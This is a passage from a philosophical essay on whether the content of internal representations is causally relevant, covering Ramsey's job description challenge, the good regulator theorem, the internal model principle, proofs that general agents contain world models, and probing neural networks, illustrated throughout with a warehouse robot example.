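Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a proper intervention. Michael Baumgartner objects that nobody can intervene on a mental state without also changing the brain state that underlies it, so a change in behaviour never shows that the mental state was responsible. Woodward replies that an experimenter need not hold the underlying state fixed, because it cannot stay the same when the mental state changes. Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016) argue in *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference* that this dispute affects which experiments can support causal conclusions. On Woodward's view, experiments that change people's mental states can show that those states affect the brain, and brain stimulation can show that the brain affects mental states. On Baumgartner's view, only the stimulation experiments support a causal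 conclusion.

Woodward's reply is less useful for content than for other mental properties, because it covers cases where the physical state fixes the mental one, and the flag's voltage does not fix its content. The duplicate robot shows that content can vary while the vehicle stays the same. Interventions therefore show that content is a good guide to action within a fleet whose flags are all about corridors, but not that it adds anything to the vehicle's effect in a particular robot.

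The same vehicle can also have a different content in another system. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting an activation pattern from one language model into another. The insertion shifted the second model's output towards topics related to the original input, but the text it then wrote diverged from the original content. The paper therefore claims to have transferred a vehicle but not its content.

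### Resemblance as a cause of success

Gerard O'Brien thinks Dretske chose the wrong relation between a state and the world. One of Dretske's examples is a thermostat containing a strip of two metals, which bends as the room cools until it closes a switch. The temperature causes the strip to bend, and the strip's curvature also matches the temperature, degree by degree. O'Brien argues that the match explains how the strip controls the heater. A strip that cooled with the room but kept its shape would never turn on the heater, but one whose curvature matched the temperature for some other reason would still turn it on at the right time.

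Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, makes a similar case for maps, which he later developed with Marcin Miłkowski. His example, from Robert Cummins and William Ramsey, is a toy car that has to get through an S-shaped track without sensors. As the car moves forward, a rudder moves along an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the steering wheel, so the car follows the same curve as the groove. It gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track, and it crashes if someone changes the shape of either one. On an interventionist account, the resemblance is therefore a cause of the car's success.

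The best objection is that the resemblance between the groove and the track explains the car's success but not its movement. On a straight track, the groove would still turn the same car's wheels one way and then the other until the car hit a wall. Changing the track therefore changes whether the car gets through but not how it steers. Changing the groove does change the steering, but it does so by altering the car itself. Since the idleness argument's conclusion is about movement, the resemblance does not refute it.

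Gładziejewski can accept this, because he thinks representations explain how a system manages to do something, not why it made a particular movement. An explanation of how the car can get through the track would leave out the most important fact about its design if it didn't mention the match between the groove and the track. But resemblance alone doesn't settle what the groove represents, since the groove may also match a bend in a river. Egan makes the same point about internal structures in general.

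### Egan's reply: content is a gloss

Egan accepts that content is not a cause. Vehicles are physical structures that have effects, but content is what she calls an explanatory gloss, a description theorists use to connect those structures to the ability they want to explain. A full theory of how the warehouse robot avoids pallets would specify the robot's circuits, its calculations and the normal correlation between the flag and obstructions. Egan thinks such a theory would explain the robot's successes and failures without the claim that the flag represents anything.

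The gloss is still useful. It shows how calculations on voltages amount to finding a clear route, and helps people keep track of what happens inside a complicated system. It can also stand in for a theory nobody has worked out yet. For example, a vision scientist may say some structure represents edges before knowing how the brain computes them.

Egan thinks a state's content depends partly on what the theorist is trying to explain. A biologist studying how frogs live could be right to say that a frog's visual state represents a fly, while one studying how the frog's eyes work could be right to say that the same state represents a small, dark, moving thing.

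Ramsey holds that a theory of representation should not explain representation away, and Egan's theory may seem to do this. She replies that successful explanations often look this way. Biochemistry, for example, explains life without the vital force that people once believed in, and nobody now thinks it explains life away.

Error is a harder problem for Egan. If a thumbprint raises the flag, the robot wastes time on a detour regardless of what anyone wants to explain. But whether the flag is false depends on whether we say it represents an obstruction or a dark shape in the image. Egan can still call the detour a failure at the robot's task, but she has to give up the idea that the flag itself was mistaken, independently of how people interpret it. Her full theory also includes the correlation between the flag and the corridor, so she and O'Brien agree that a relation to the world helps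 explain success. They disagree about whether that relation is enough to determine what the flag represents.

### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey distinguishes what gives a representation its particular content from what makes something a representation at all. Calling an internal state a representation should tell us what it does in the system, just as calling the heart a pump tells us what it does in the body. Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what the state does, in causal or physical terms, and how its content is relevant to that job.

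Ramsey thinks that many of the states scientists call representations fail the challenge. His main target is receptors or detectors, states that something in the environment reliably activates. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but nobody says its job is to represent them. If every such response counted as a representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would mean only that certain conditions trigger certain states. Ramsey sees a detector as just a relay in a causal chain. The warehouse robot's flag looks like such a relay, since a pallet changes the camera image, the image changes the flag, and the flag changes the route.

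Rupert agrees that detection occurs throughout nature, but argues that it can still help explain thought. Electrostatic forces also occur everywhere, yet they help explain how cells copy DNA into RNA. Their role depends on the larger system in which they operate. On Rupert's account, a detector becomes a mental representation when it meets three conditions. It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It helps guide behaviour towards the thing it detects. And it has this role because of processes characteristic of cognition, such as learning from errors.

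He also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, that detectors merely react to their targets. Some cells in the visual system respond to edges at a particular angle. They help a person see a table, and the person may then put a coffee cup on it or push it against a door to keep out intruders. The cells do not trigger either response by themselves.

Ramsey could reply that Rupert describes an impressive system around the detector but does not show that the detector does more than pass on a signal. This reply is more convincing for the flag than for the edge cells, because the flag has only one use. Rupert's account would also treat two otherwise identical flags differently if one robot had learned to use its flag and a programmer had written the other robot's rule. That is reasonable given Rupert's aim of defining mental representation, but it does not show that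 the programmed flag represents nothing.

### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski answers Ramsey with four conditions that together are meant to be sufficient for a mechanism to use representations. He does not claim that each is necessary.

The first is structural resemblance. Relations among parts of the vehicle must match relations among parts of what it represents, as on a map. The match can be partial, but it must affect whether the mechanism works, as it does in the toy car.

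The second condition is action guidance. Another part of the mechanism, called the consumer, has to use the vehicle to do something whose success depends on the outside world. The consumer must be in causal contact with the vehicle but not with the things the vehicle represents. In the toy car, the steering wheel is the consumer, and the groove guides it.

Under these two conditions, too many things might still count as representations. François Tonneau objects that opening a door depends on whether the key's shape fits the lock, yet a key does not represent a lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds decouplability, which means that the vehicle must be able to guide action when what it represents is not acting on it. In the weak form, which is all he requires, neither the vehicle nor its consumer is in causal contact with the thing represented. The groove meets this condition because the track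 does not affect the groove or the steering wheel. In the strong form, the whole system is out of causal contact with the thing represented. A car that tried out different grooves on a miniature track before setting off would meet the strong form.

The last condition is error detection, which means that the mechanism must be able to find out that a representation is false. An agent can do this by noticing when an action fails, since it cannot compare the representation with the world directly. Gładziejewski takes this idea from Mark Bickhard.

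The table applies the conditions to the warehouse robot, assuming that it has a bumper that registers collisions and a program that uses them to correct its records.

| Condition | Map | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Structural resemblance | Yes: distances on the map match distances between shelves | No: a single bit has no parts to arrange |
| Action guidance | Yes: the planner uses it to choose a route | Yes: the planner uses it to choose a route |
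| Decouplability | Yes: the robot can plan a route from its charger, without sensing the shelves | No: the camera keeps resetting the flag |
| Error detection | Partly: a collision reveals a shelf that is missing from the map | Partly: a collision reveals a false "clear" |

The flag's first "No" is open to dispute. Although a single bit has no parts, its changes over a day match the changes in the corridor, much as the curvature of O'Brien's metal strip matches the temperature. If matching over time counts as resemblance, most detectors resemble what they detect, and the first condition no longer separates maps from detectors. Decouplability is then the main way to tell them apart. The flag could be decouplable if the robot stored the day's readings and used them that night to plan the next day's trips.

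The robot can discover some of its errors but not others. If the flag is wrongly at 0, the robot drives into a pallet and its bumper registers the collision. If a thumbprint holds the flag at 1, the robot takes the long way and arrives safely, so nothing reveals that the main corridor was clear. If the map shows a shelf that someone has removed, the robot will keep driving around the empty space. To find these errors, it would sometimes have to act against its own representations.

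The map comes closer to Gładziejewski's standard than the flag does. This shows that the flag does less of what maps do, and that calling it a representation adds less to an ordinary causal explanation of the robot's route. The flag may still represent something, since none of his conditions is necessary on its own.

### States that say what to do

Unlike maps and detectors, which are about how things are, intentions and blueprints are about what to do. Ward (2026) argues in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* that existing answers to Ramsey's challenge neglect them. She calls states that shape what a system does "directive states" and asks which of them are representations.

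Some directive states are just triggers. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle contracts, but Ward does not think the cell represents a command to contract. A simple causal explanation is enough, because the cell can cause the contraction in only one way. By contrast, a state in the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movements, can produce the same outcome through different movements. For example, it can lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers or from a different starting position.

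On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if it makes a specific contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means that changing the details of the state changes the details of the outcome. The state only has to be able to produce different behaviours, so a premotor state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would produce a different grasp after the animal lost a finger.

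The warehouse robot's goal cell meets both requirements. When the cell contains "dock 3", the robot drives to dock 3, taking the long way if the main corridor is blocked. Changing the entry to "dock 5" makes it drive to dock 5 instead. A charged battery also helps the robot reach dock 3, but it does not represent that goal, because it would help equally with any other. The voltage that turns a wheel motor only triggers the motor's motion.

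On Ward's account, content helps explain action even if the vehicle does all the causing. Tracing the voltages on one trip explains each turn the robot made, but not why it would also have reached dock 3 if a pallet had forced it to take different turns. Saying that its goal was dock 3 identifies what all those possible trips have in common.

The main difficulty is deciding when two behaviours are different. The heart can pump blood at 80 or 90 beats a minute, and if these count as two ways of circulating blood, the heart would seem to represent a command after all. Ward suggests two replies. The first lets the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, but then whether something is a representation depends partly on what people want to explain, much as content does for Egan. The second counts two behaviours as different only if the consumer, the part of the system that uses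 the state, treats them differently. Ward admits that this could become circular, because the consumer's response would help define both the behaviours and the test.

Her standard also conflicts with how some scientists speak, because many of the states they call motor commands would count as triggers. Ward accepts this and thinks scientists use the word "represent" too freely. In the warehouse robot, her account distinguishes two states that an engineer might both call instructions. The goal cell specifies the destination but leaves the route open, while the signal to a wheel motor fixes a single movement.

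## Whether acting well requires a model of the world

A robot might reach dock 3 by predicting the effect of each move, or just by reacting to what its sensors detect. A world model is a representation that predicts how the environment will change, usually as a result of the agent's actions. Some machines do well without anything that looks like a world model, yet several theorems are supposed to show that every successful agent has one.

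### Machines without an obvious model

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned a path through the model, and then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks left out the model. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) describes robots whose separate parts work in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. His slogan was that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at the room again does not need to remember it.

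How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* quotes Brooks's description of his first robot, Allen, which had three layers of control. The lowest layer avoided obstacles by treating each sonar echo as a push away from the object, which weakened with the square of the distance. A wall one metre to the left would push Allen right with a strength of 1, and a box two metres to the right would push it left with a strength of 0.25, so Allen would move right. The middle layer picked a new random direction about every ten seconds and added it to these pushes. The top layer looked for distant open places and steered towards them, judging Allen's progress by how far its wheels had turned.

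Allen had representations, even though it had no map. Its record of progress depended on the distance it had travelled, affected where it went next, and was wrong if a wheel slipped. In a later paper, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks rejected the traditional methods of representation in AI but accepted that his robots could contain "partial models of the world".

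The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a simple vehicle with a light sensor on each side and a motor for each of its two wheels. The left sensor drives the right wheel, the right sensor drives the left wheel, and more light makes a wheel turn faster. If a lamp is on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, towards the lamp. With uncrossed wires it would turn away. Each wire's voltage depends on the brightness on one side, so it might represent that brightness. But no part of the vehicle represents the lamp's direction, because the direction affects the difference between the two voltages and no part of the circuit computes that difference. The vehicle turns because its wheels run at different speeds.

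In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used James Watt's steam-engine governor to question whether thinking involves representations at all. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, which partly closes the steam valve and slows the engine. Van Gelder contrasted this with an imaginary governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates a correction. That device would represent the engine's speed, but van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms in Watt's governor does.

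At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle follows from the speed:

cos θ = g / (l × ω²)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm, and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. With half-metre arms, the angle is about 44 degrees at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns. The formula doesn't hold while the speed is changing, because the arms lag behind. Van Gelder also argued that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and that equations describing both together explain the governor better than talk of representation does.

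The angle of a centrifugal governor's arms could represent the engine's speed even though it lags behind the speed and also affects it. A map can be out of date, and any agent that acts on what it represents may change it. The angle tracks the speed, controls the valve, and can be wrong if rust jams a hinge. Ramsey's job description challenge, which is to show that a state functions as a representation, still applies because the arms may only relay a signal. But even if the angle does represent the speed, the governor has no world model, because nothing in it predicts how fast the engine would run with the valve wide open.

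So these machines are better evidence that an agent can act well without a world model than that it can do so without representations. Their tasks are also easy in one respect, because the information they need reaches their sensors when they need it. If a robot has to choose a corridor before it can see down it, the robot cannot rely on looking again for the information it needs.

### The good regulator theorem

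A regulator keeps something steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that regulation requires making a model. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

In their theorem, the state of a system, S, and the action of a regulator, R, together determine an outcome, Z. Each state has a fixed probability, and the regulator's behaviour consists of the probability of each action in each state. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem is that in the simplest optimal regulator, the action is a function of the system's state.

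To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so an optimal regulator produces only one outcome in each state. If several actions would lead to that outcome, the regulator might still choose among them at random, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator takes one action in each state.

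This is much less than the title suggests. For example, suppose a warehouse robot can take either a long route or the main corridor. The long route always takes six minutes. The corridor takes four minutes when it is clear and ten when pallets block it, which happens half the time.

| Robot's rule | Journey times | Average | Entropy of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the main corridor when clear, the long way when blocked | 4 or 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 bit |
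| Always take the long way | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 0 bits |

By Conant and Ashby's standard, the second robot is the better regulator, although it is slower on average. It also counts as a model of the corridor, because "always the long way" is a constant function of the corridor's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem allows such constant functions. Wentworth (2021) makes the same complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, using the example of a regulator that copies the system's state as its output.

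Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but describe all of these as unnecessarily complex. Their proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the exact state of the system. A reader of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that this leaves out ordinary thermostats, which measure the room they control, not the weather that disturbs it. Conant and Ashby discuss such feedback but consider it inferior. For example, a centre in a cow's brain responds to cooling blood, so it can act only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can start producing heat before then.

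### When a memory has to contain a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem by adding a memory. The regulator receives some information, stores part of it, and later receives more information that determines what task it faces. It then acts on the stored part and the new information. Wentworth shows that the memory must contain exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the first batch of information, if four conditions hold:

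1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. It receives information in at least two stages and has to remember the first.
3. It stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The possible tasks are varied enough that any two different sets of probabilities call for different actions in at least one task.

Suppose the robot looks at the corridor in the morning and receives its orders later. The long way takes an extra minute, and finding a pallet in the way causes a delay that depends on the order. If the delay would be three minutes, the robot should take the long way when the chance of a blockage is above one third. A robot that stored "probably clear" for both a 30 and a 40 percent chance of blockage would make the wrong choice in one of the two cases. With enough different orders, every difference in probability matters to some decision, so the memory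 has to preserve all of them. It should not preserve the colour of the pallets unless the colour helps to predict whether they will still be there.

This result is closer to what people usually mean by having a model, because the memory has to hold probabilities that are useful for many different decisions. But it assumes an agent that decides perfectly and stores no more information than it needs, which no real agent does. Wentworth was unsure whether a regulator with imperfect information would fit Conant and Ashby's original aim of reducing entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has since proved a version for that case.

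### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that can regulate against a class of outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them (summarised in Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*). The controller uses this model to generate signals that cancel the disturbances.

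Suppose a robot should travel at 1 metre per second, and a ramp slows it by 0.5 metres per second unless its motor works harder. One controller gives the motor a boost equal to four times the shortfall in speed. The robot settles at 0.9 metres per second, where a shortfall of 0.1 produces a boost of 0.4. It cannot reach full speed on the ramp, because with no shortfall there would be no boost. Watt's governor has the same defect. A heavier load requires a wider valve opening, and the valve opens wider only when the governor's arms drop, which happens only when the engine runs more slowly.

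A better controller stores the boost and adds half of the current shortfall to it at each step. The boost rises from 0 to 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and approaches 0.5 as the shortfall disappears. From then on the controller detects no error, so it has to maintain the right boost without one. It can do so because the stored boost, like the ramp's effect, stays the same from one step to the next, which makes it an internal model of that effect. If the floor rose and fell in regular waves, a stored constant would not be enough, and the controller would need an internal oscillation with the same rhythm.

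The stored boost looks like a simple representation because it tracks the ramp's effect and drives the motor, and it is briefly wrong when the ramp ends, making the robot go too fast. But it tracks only the total effect of everything that slows the robot, so a gentler ramp and a worn tyre together could produce the same boost.

According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), the classical principle applies to linear systems, whose response doubles when the disturbance doubles, and extending it to other systems requires further assumptions. The principle also requires robust regulation, in which the error falls to zero even if the system differs slightly from its design. A robot that only has to stay above 0.8 metres per second can manage without the stored boost.

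*The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* describes a more abstract version. If two systems evolve together and one of them runs without input from the other, then they have the same structure at some level of detail. A reader suggested that the theorem assumes its conclusion. The paper's author largely agreed, but added that the theorem's originators thought real controllers meet its assumptions when they work as intended.

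Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle define "model" so loosely that the term covers systems that use no internal model. On this view, neither result is even evidence that agents need one. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the system it models, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The robot that always takes the long way clearly fails this test. The controller with the stored boost is a harder case. The boost amounts to a prediction that the ramp will continue, but the robot can use it for only one purpose. The robot's route planner, for example, could not use it to work out how long a journey over the ramp would take.

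Ruffini's own theorem uses an even broader definition, under which a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program allows a shorter description of the world than would otherwise be possible. The theorem compares the complexity of the world's output with the regulator switched on and off. If switching it on reduces the complexity by 80 bits, explanations in which the world and the regulator share much less than 80 bits of information become very unlikely, because each bit below 80 halves the upper limit on their probability. But this measure is symmetric, like mutual information, and the regulator need not have any internal state that uses the shared information.

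### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that every good regulator has a model, though the model is partly the observer's. In their theorem, an agent has an internal state that determines its action and changes with each sensor reading. An observer decides which combinations of agent and environment states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it.

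A thermostat, for example, might have to keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 19 or below, "fine" at 20 and "hot" at 21 or above. A "cold" reading turns the heater on, "hot" turns it off, and "fine" leaves it as it is.

| Heater now | Room now | Room next | New reading | Heater next |
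|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Fine | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | Hot | Off |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Fine | Off |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Cold | On |

Once the system is in one of these four combinations, it stays among them. The room is at 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, so an observer can interpret "on" as a belief that the room is at one of those temperatures. Similarly, the observer can interpret "off" as a belief that it is at 20 or 21.

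These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who believed the room was at 19 or 20 and the heater was warming it by a degree would expect 20 or 21 next. A "hot" reading would rule out 20, which fits the belief attributed to "off". A "fine" reading would leave only 20, but the thermostat goes back to the vaguer belief "19 or 20". Virgo and colleagues allow this because an agent may forget information.

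Their theorem is that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can in this way attribute beliefs to it that update consistently and imply that its goal is always met. Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, it does not require the agent to observe the environment fully or to be as simple as possible. It applies only to systems that change in steps and without randomness.

The model may be trivial, however. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only a single, unchanging belief to it. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues rule out suspects. They place many artificial creatures, including Braitenberg's vehicles, in between. The observer also has to choose where the agent ends, what its goal is, and which closed set to use, and the attributed beliefs depend on these choices.

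The attributed beliefs depend on real patterns in how the system behaves, so they are not arbitrary, but they can be false. If someone opens a window and the room drops to 15 degrees, the observer must say that the thermostat wrongly believes the room is at 19 or 20. Under the theorem, however, a doorstop also has a model, so the theorem cannot establish whether acting well requires a model in Thobani's stricter sense.

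### Agents that can pursue many goals

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind exclude doorstops and constant policies by requiring the agent to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that if the range is wide enough, the agent's policy determines an approximate model of its environment.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent can fully observe the state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy takes the goal and everything that has happened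 so far and returns an action without randomness.

The agent can be imperfect. Its failure rate, δ, means that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

Suppose an engineer wants to find out how often a push from the robot opens a sticky door, without looking inside the robot or at the door. The engineer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

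- start with a push, then go to the door 50 times and open it on at most k of the 50 tries; or
- start with a beep, then go to the door 50 times and open it on more than k of the 50 tries.

The robot has to push the door on every try, so it cannot influence the count. It can only bet on the more likely result, and its first push or beep shows which result it bet on. The engineer then repeats the question with different values of k. If a push really opens the door half the time, the chances are as follows.

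| k | At most k openings in 50 | More than k openings in 50 | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 34% | 66% | Beep |
| 24 | 44% | 56% | Beep |
| 25 | 56% | 44% | Push |
| 26 | 66% | 34% | Push |

A perfect agent switches from beeping to pushing at k = 25, so the engineer estimates the probability as 25/50 = 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose a bet only half as likely to succeed as the other. It could switch anywhere from k = 23 to k = 27, so the estimate would be between 0.46 and 0.54.

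Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error. If P is the true probability of a transition, such as the door opening after a push, then

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each try at the door adds two steps to the goal: reaching the door to push it, and the result. The initial push or beep adds one more, so fifty tries make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5, the formula limits the error to √(0.5/100) ≈ 0.07 if the failure rate is 0, and to √(0.5/50) = 0.10 if it is 0.5. These limits are looser than the results for the door because the formula covers every probability and number of tries.

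Even a poor agent reveals a lot if it can pursue long enough goals. With a failure rate of 0.99 on goals of depth 5,001, the error for P = 0.5 is still at most 0.10. The error can be much larger relative to the probability when events are rare. If a push opened the door only once in a thousand times, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 could be as high as 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about events that hardly ever happen.

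Agents do not need a model if they only have goals that they must achieve with their next action. A second theorem shows that even a perfect policy for such goals puts no limit on any transition probability. The robot that learned when to follow its corridor flag illustrates why. It took the long way when the flag was at 1 because it had learned a value of 0.9 for that choice and 0.1 for the other. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 would have led to the same choice, so an observer who saw only its choices could not tell which values it had learned. But the robot had 0.9 in its memory, so an agent can contain information about the world that its policy does not reveal.

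### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

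| Longest goal depth | Average error after 500 steps | Average error after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

The estimates improved as agents gained experience and as the goals became longer. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the failure rate, but the average error was still low.

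However, these agents already had an explicit world model, which they had learned from experience and used to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would come to contain one. Most of the remaining error probably comes from inaccuracies in the agents' own models. There were 100 combinations of state and action, so 10,000 random steps gave about 100 trials of each. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by 0.03 or 0.04. These inaccuracies would also explain why goals deeper than 100 made so little difference.

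The procedure would be hard to use on a realistic environment. Even this small one has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions, and the engineer has to ask several questions about each. Richens and colleagues hope for faster methods, partly because people could use the extracted models to check the plans of agents that understand their environment better than people do.

### Encoding a model and using one

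Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained for a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model, so there is no "model-free" route to general agents. This directly challenges Brooks, but the theorem does not apply to his robot Allen, which would have had to accept new goals, including strange ones such as bumping into a door on at most 24 of 50 tries. The proof needs only a few such goals, about as many as the depth n. But an agent could excel at every task people actually give it and still fail at these, in which case the theorem would not show that it has a model.

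The most important limit, which Richens and colleagues state themselves, is that they prove the agent's policy encodes a world model but not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows.

Suppose an agent acts by consulting a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every combination of goal and history. The agent would meet the theorem's conditions, and an engineer could work out from the table that the door opens half the time. The engineer would have to compare many entries to get this figure, because no single entry contains it. The agent's actions depend on the entries, but it looks up only one at a time, so it may have no internal state that represents how often the door opens.

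No real agent could store such a table. Even a world with 20 states has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real agent that handles many long goals has to use something more compact, and storing the probabilities once and reusing them would be efficient. This makes an internal model plausible, but the theorem does not prove that the agent has one. To find out, researchers have to look for one in the agent's internal states and change it to see whether the agent's choices change.

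*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe. It also describes an exception. If every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy.

Adapting to a changed environment requires more than pursuing new goals in the same one. Richens and colleagues discuss an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Suppose a warning light and a barrier in the warehouse always switch at the same moment. A robot can predict both without knowing whether the light controls the barrier or the barrier controls the light. But if someone smashes the light, the robot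 needs a causal model to predict whether the barrier will still close.

### What the theorems imply for self-models

None of these theorems separates the agent from everything else the way the terms "self-representation" and "world-representation" do. Whether they imply that an agent needs a self-model depends on what counts as the system or environment.

The internal model principle applies even when the disturbance comes from the agent's own body. If a robot has a bent wheel that makes it wobble once per turn of the wheel, its controller needs an internal oscillation of the same frequency to cancel the wobble completely. That oscillation is a model of part of the robot. The controller would need the same oscillation if ridges in the floor caused the wobble, so nothing in the controller marks the wobble as the robot's own.

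Virgo and colleagues' theorem implies that an agent that regulates itself, such as an animal that keeps its body temperature steady, has a model of its environment, not of itself. Although the animal's goal concerns its own state, the beliefs an observer attributes to it are about its surroundings. These beliefs may include where the agent is, since the environment's state can include the agent's position.

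Richens and colleagues' theorem can imply that an agent has self-knowledge if the environment's states include facts about the agent. Suppose they include the charge in the robot's battery, and the robot can pursue goals such as finishing at most k of 50 trips with less than 20 percent charge. Its policy must then encode how its actions affect its battery. But the recovered probabilities do not show whether an outcome is due to the robot or its surroundings. If a push opens the door with probability 0.5, the cause could be a stiff door or a weak motor. The robot would need to know which if it moved to a building with lighter doors.

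The theorem also doesn't require an agent to model its own decisions. The recovered model predicts what will happen if the robot pushes the door, but not whether the robot will push it. In this respect the agent is like Alexei, who plays his video game from outside. An agent that has to predict its own future choices, or those of other copies of itself, needs a kind of self-model that none of these theorems covers.

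## Testing whether representations of the world guide what a network does

The theorems about capable agents do not settle whether an agent uses a model of its world, so researchers look for representations inside trained networks and edit them to see whether the networks' behavior changes. A comparison of two robots shows that finding a representation is not enough to establish that an agent uses it.

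### Two robots with the same records

Suppose the warehouse robot's "corridor blocked" flag is at 1 in 90 percent of the cases where pallets block the corridor and in 10 percent of the cases where it is clear. The planner also considers other things, so the robot takes the long way on 80 percent of trips when the flag is at 1 and on 20 percent when it is at 0. Its chances of taking the long way are therefore:

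Corridor blocked: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Corridor clear: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

A blockage raises the chance of a detour by 0.48. This is the product of the strengths of the two causal links, tracking (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8) and action guidance (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6).

In a second robot, the camera program sends its output along two wires. One wire sets the flag, which no other part of the robot reads. The other goes straight to the motor controller, which sends the robot the long way 80 percent of the time when the output is "blocked" and 20 percent of the time when it is "clear". In both robots, the flag is right about the corridor 90 percent of the time and predicts the route equally well, so their records look the same and only intervening on the flag can distinguish them.

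| Corridor | Flag | First robot takes the long way | Second robot takes the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Left alone | 26% | 26% |
| Clear | Engineer sets it to 1 | 80% | 26% |
| Blocked | Left alone | 74% | 74% |
| Blocked | Engineer sets it to 0 | 20% | 74% |

If the flag were held at 1 for 50 trips past a clear corridor, the first robot would make about 40 detours and the second about 13.

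The second robot is a case of causal bypassing, in which information reaches the output without passing through the state that seems to represent it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that the same could happen in a neural network if one part of a layer contained a readable model of the world but the later layers used only the other part.

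### Reading a fact with a probe

A neural network's activations aren't labelled with what they represent, so researchers first have to find the ones that carry information about a given fact. They do this with a probe, a simple function that they train separately to predict the fact from the activations. Yetman gives the example of a translation network that receives sentences in English or French. A researcher records the first layer's activations for many sentences and trains a probe to predict which language each sentence was in. If the probe predicts the language accurately, the activations carry information about it.

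Most probes are linear, which means that they calculate a score for each possible answer k by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results:

score(k) = w_k · g

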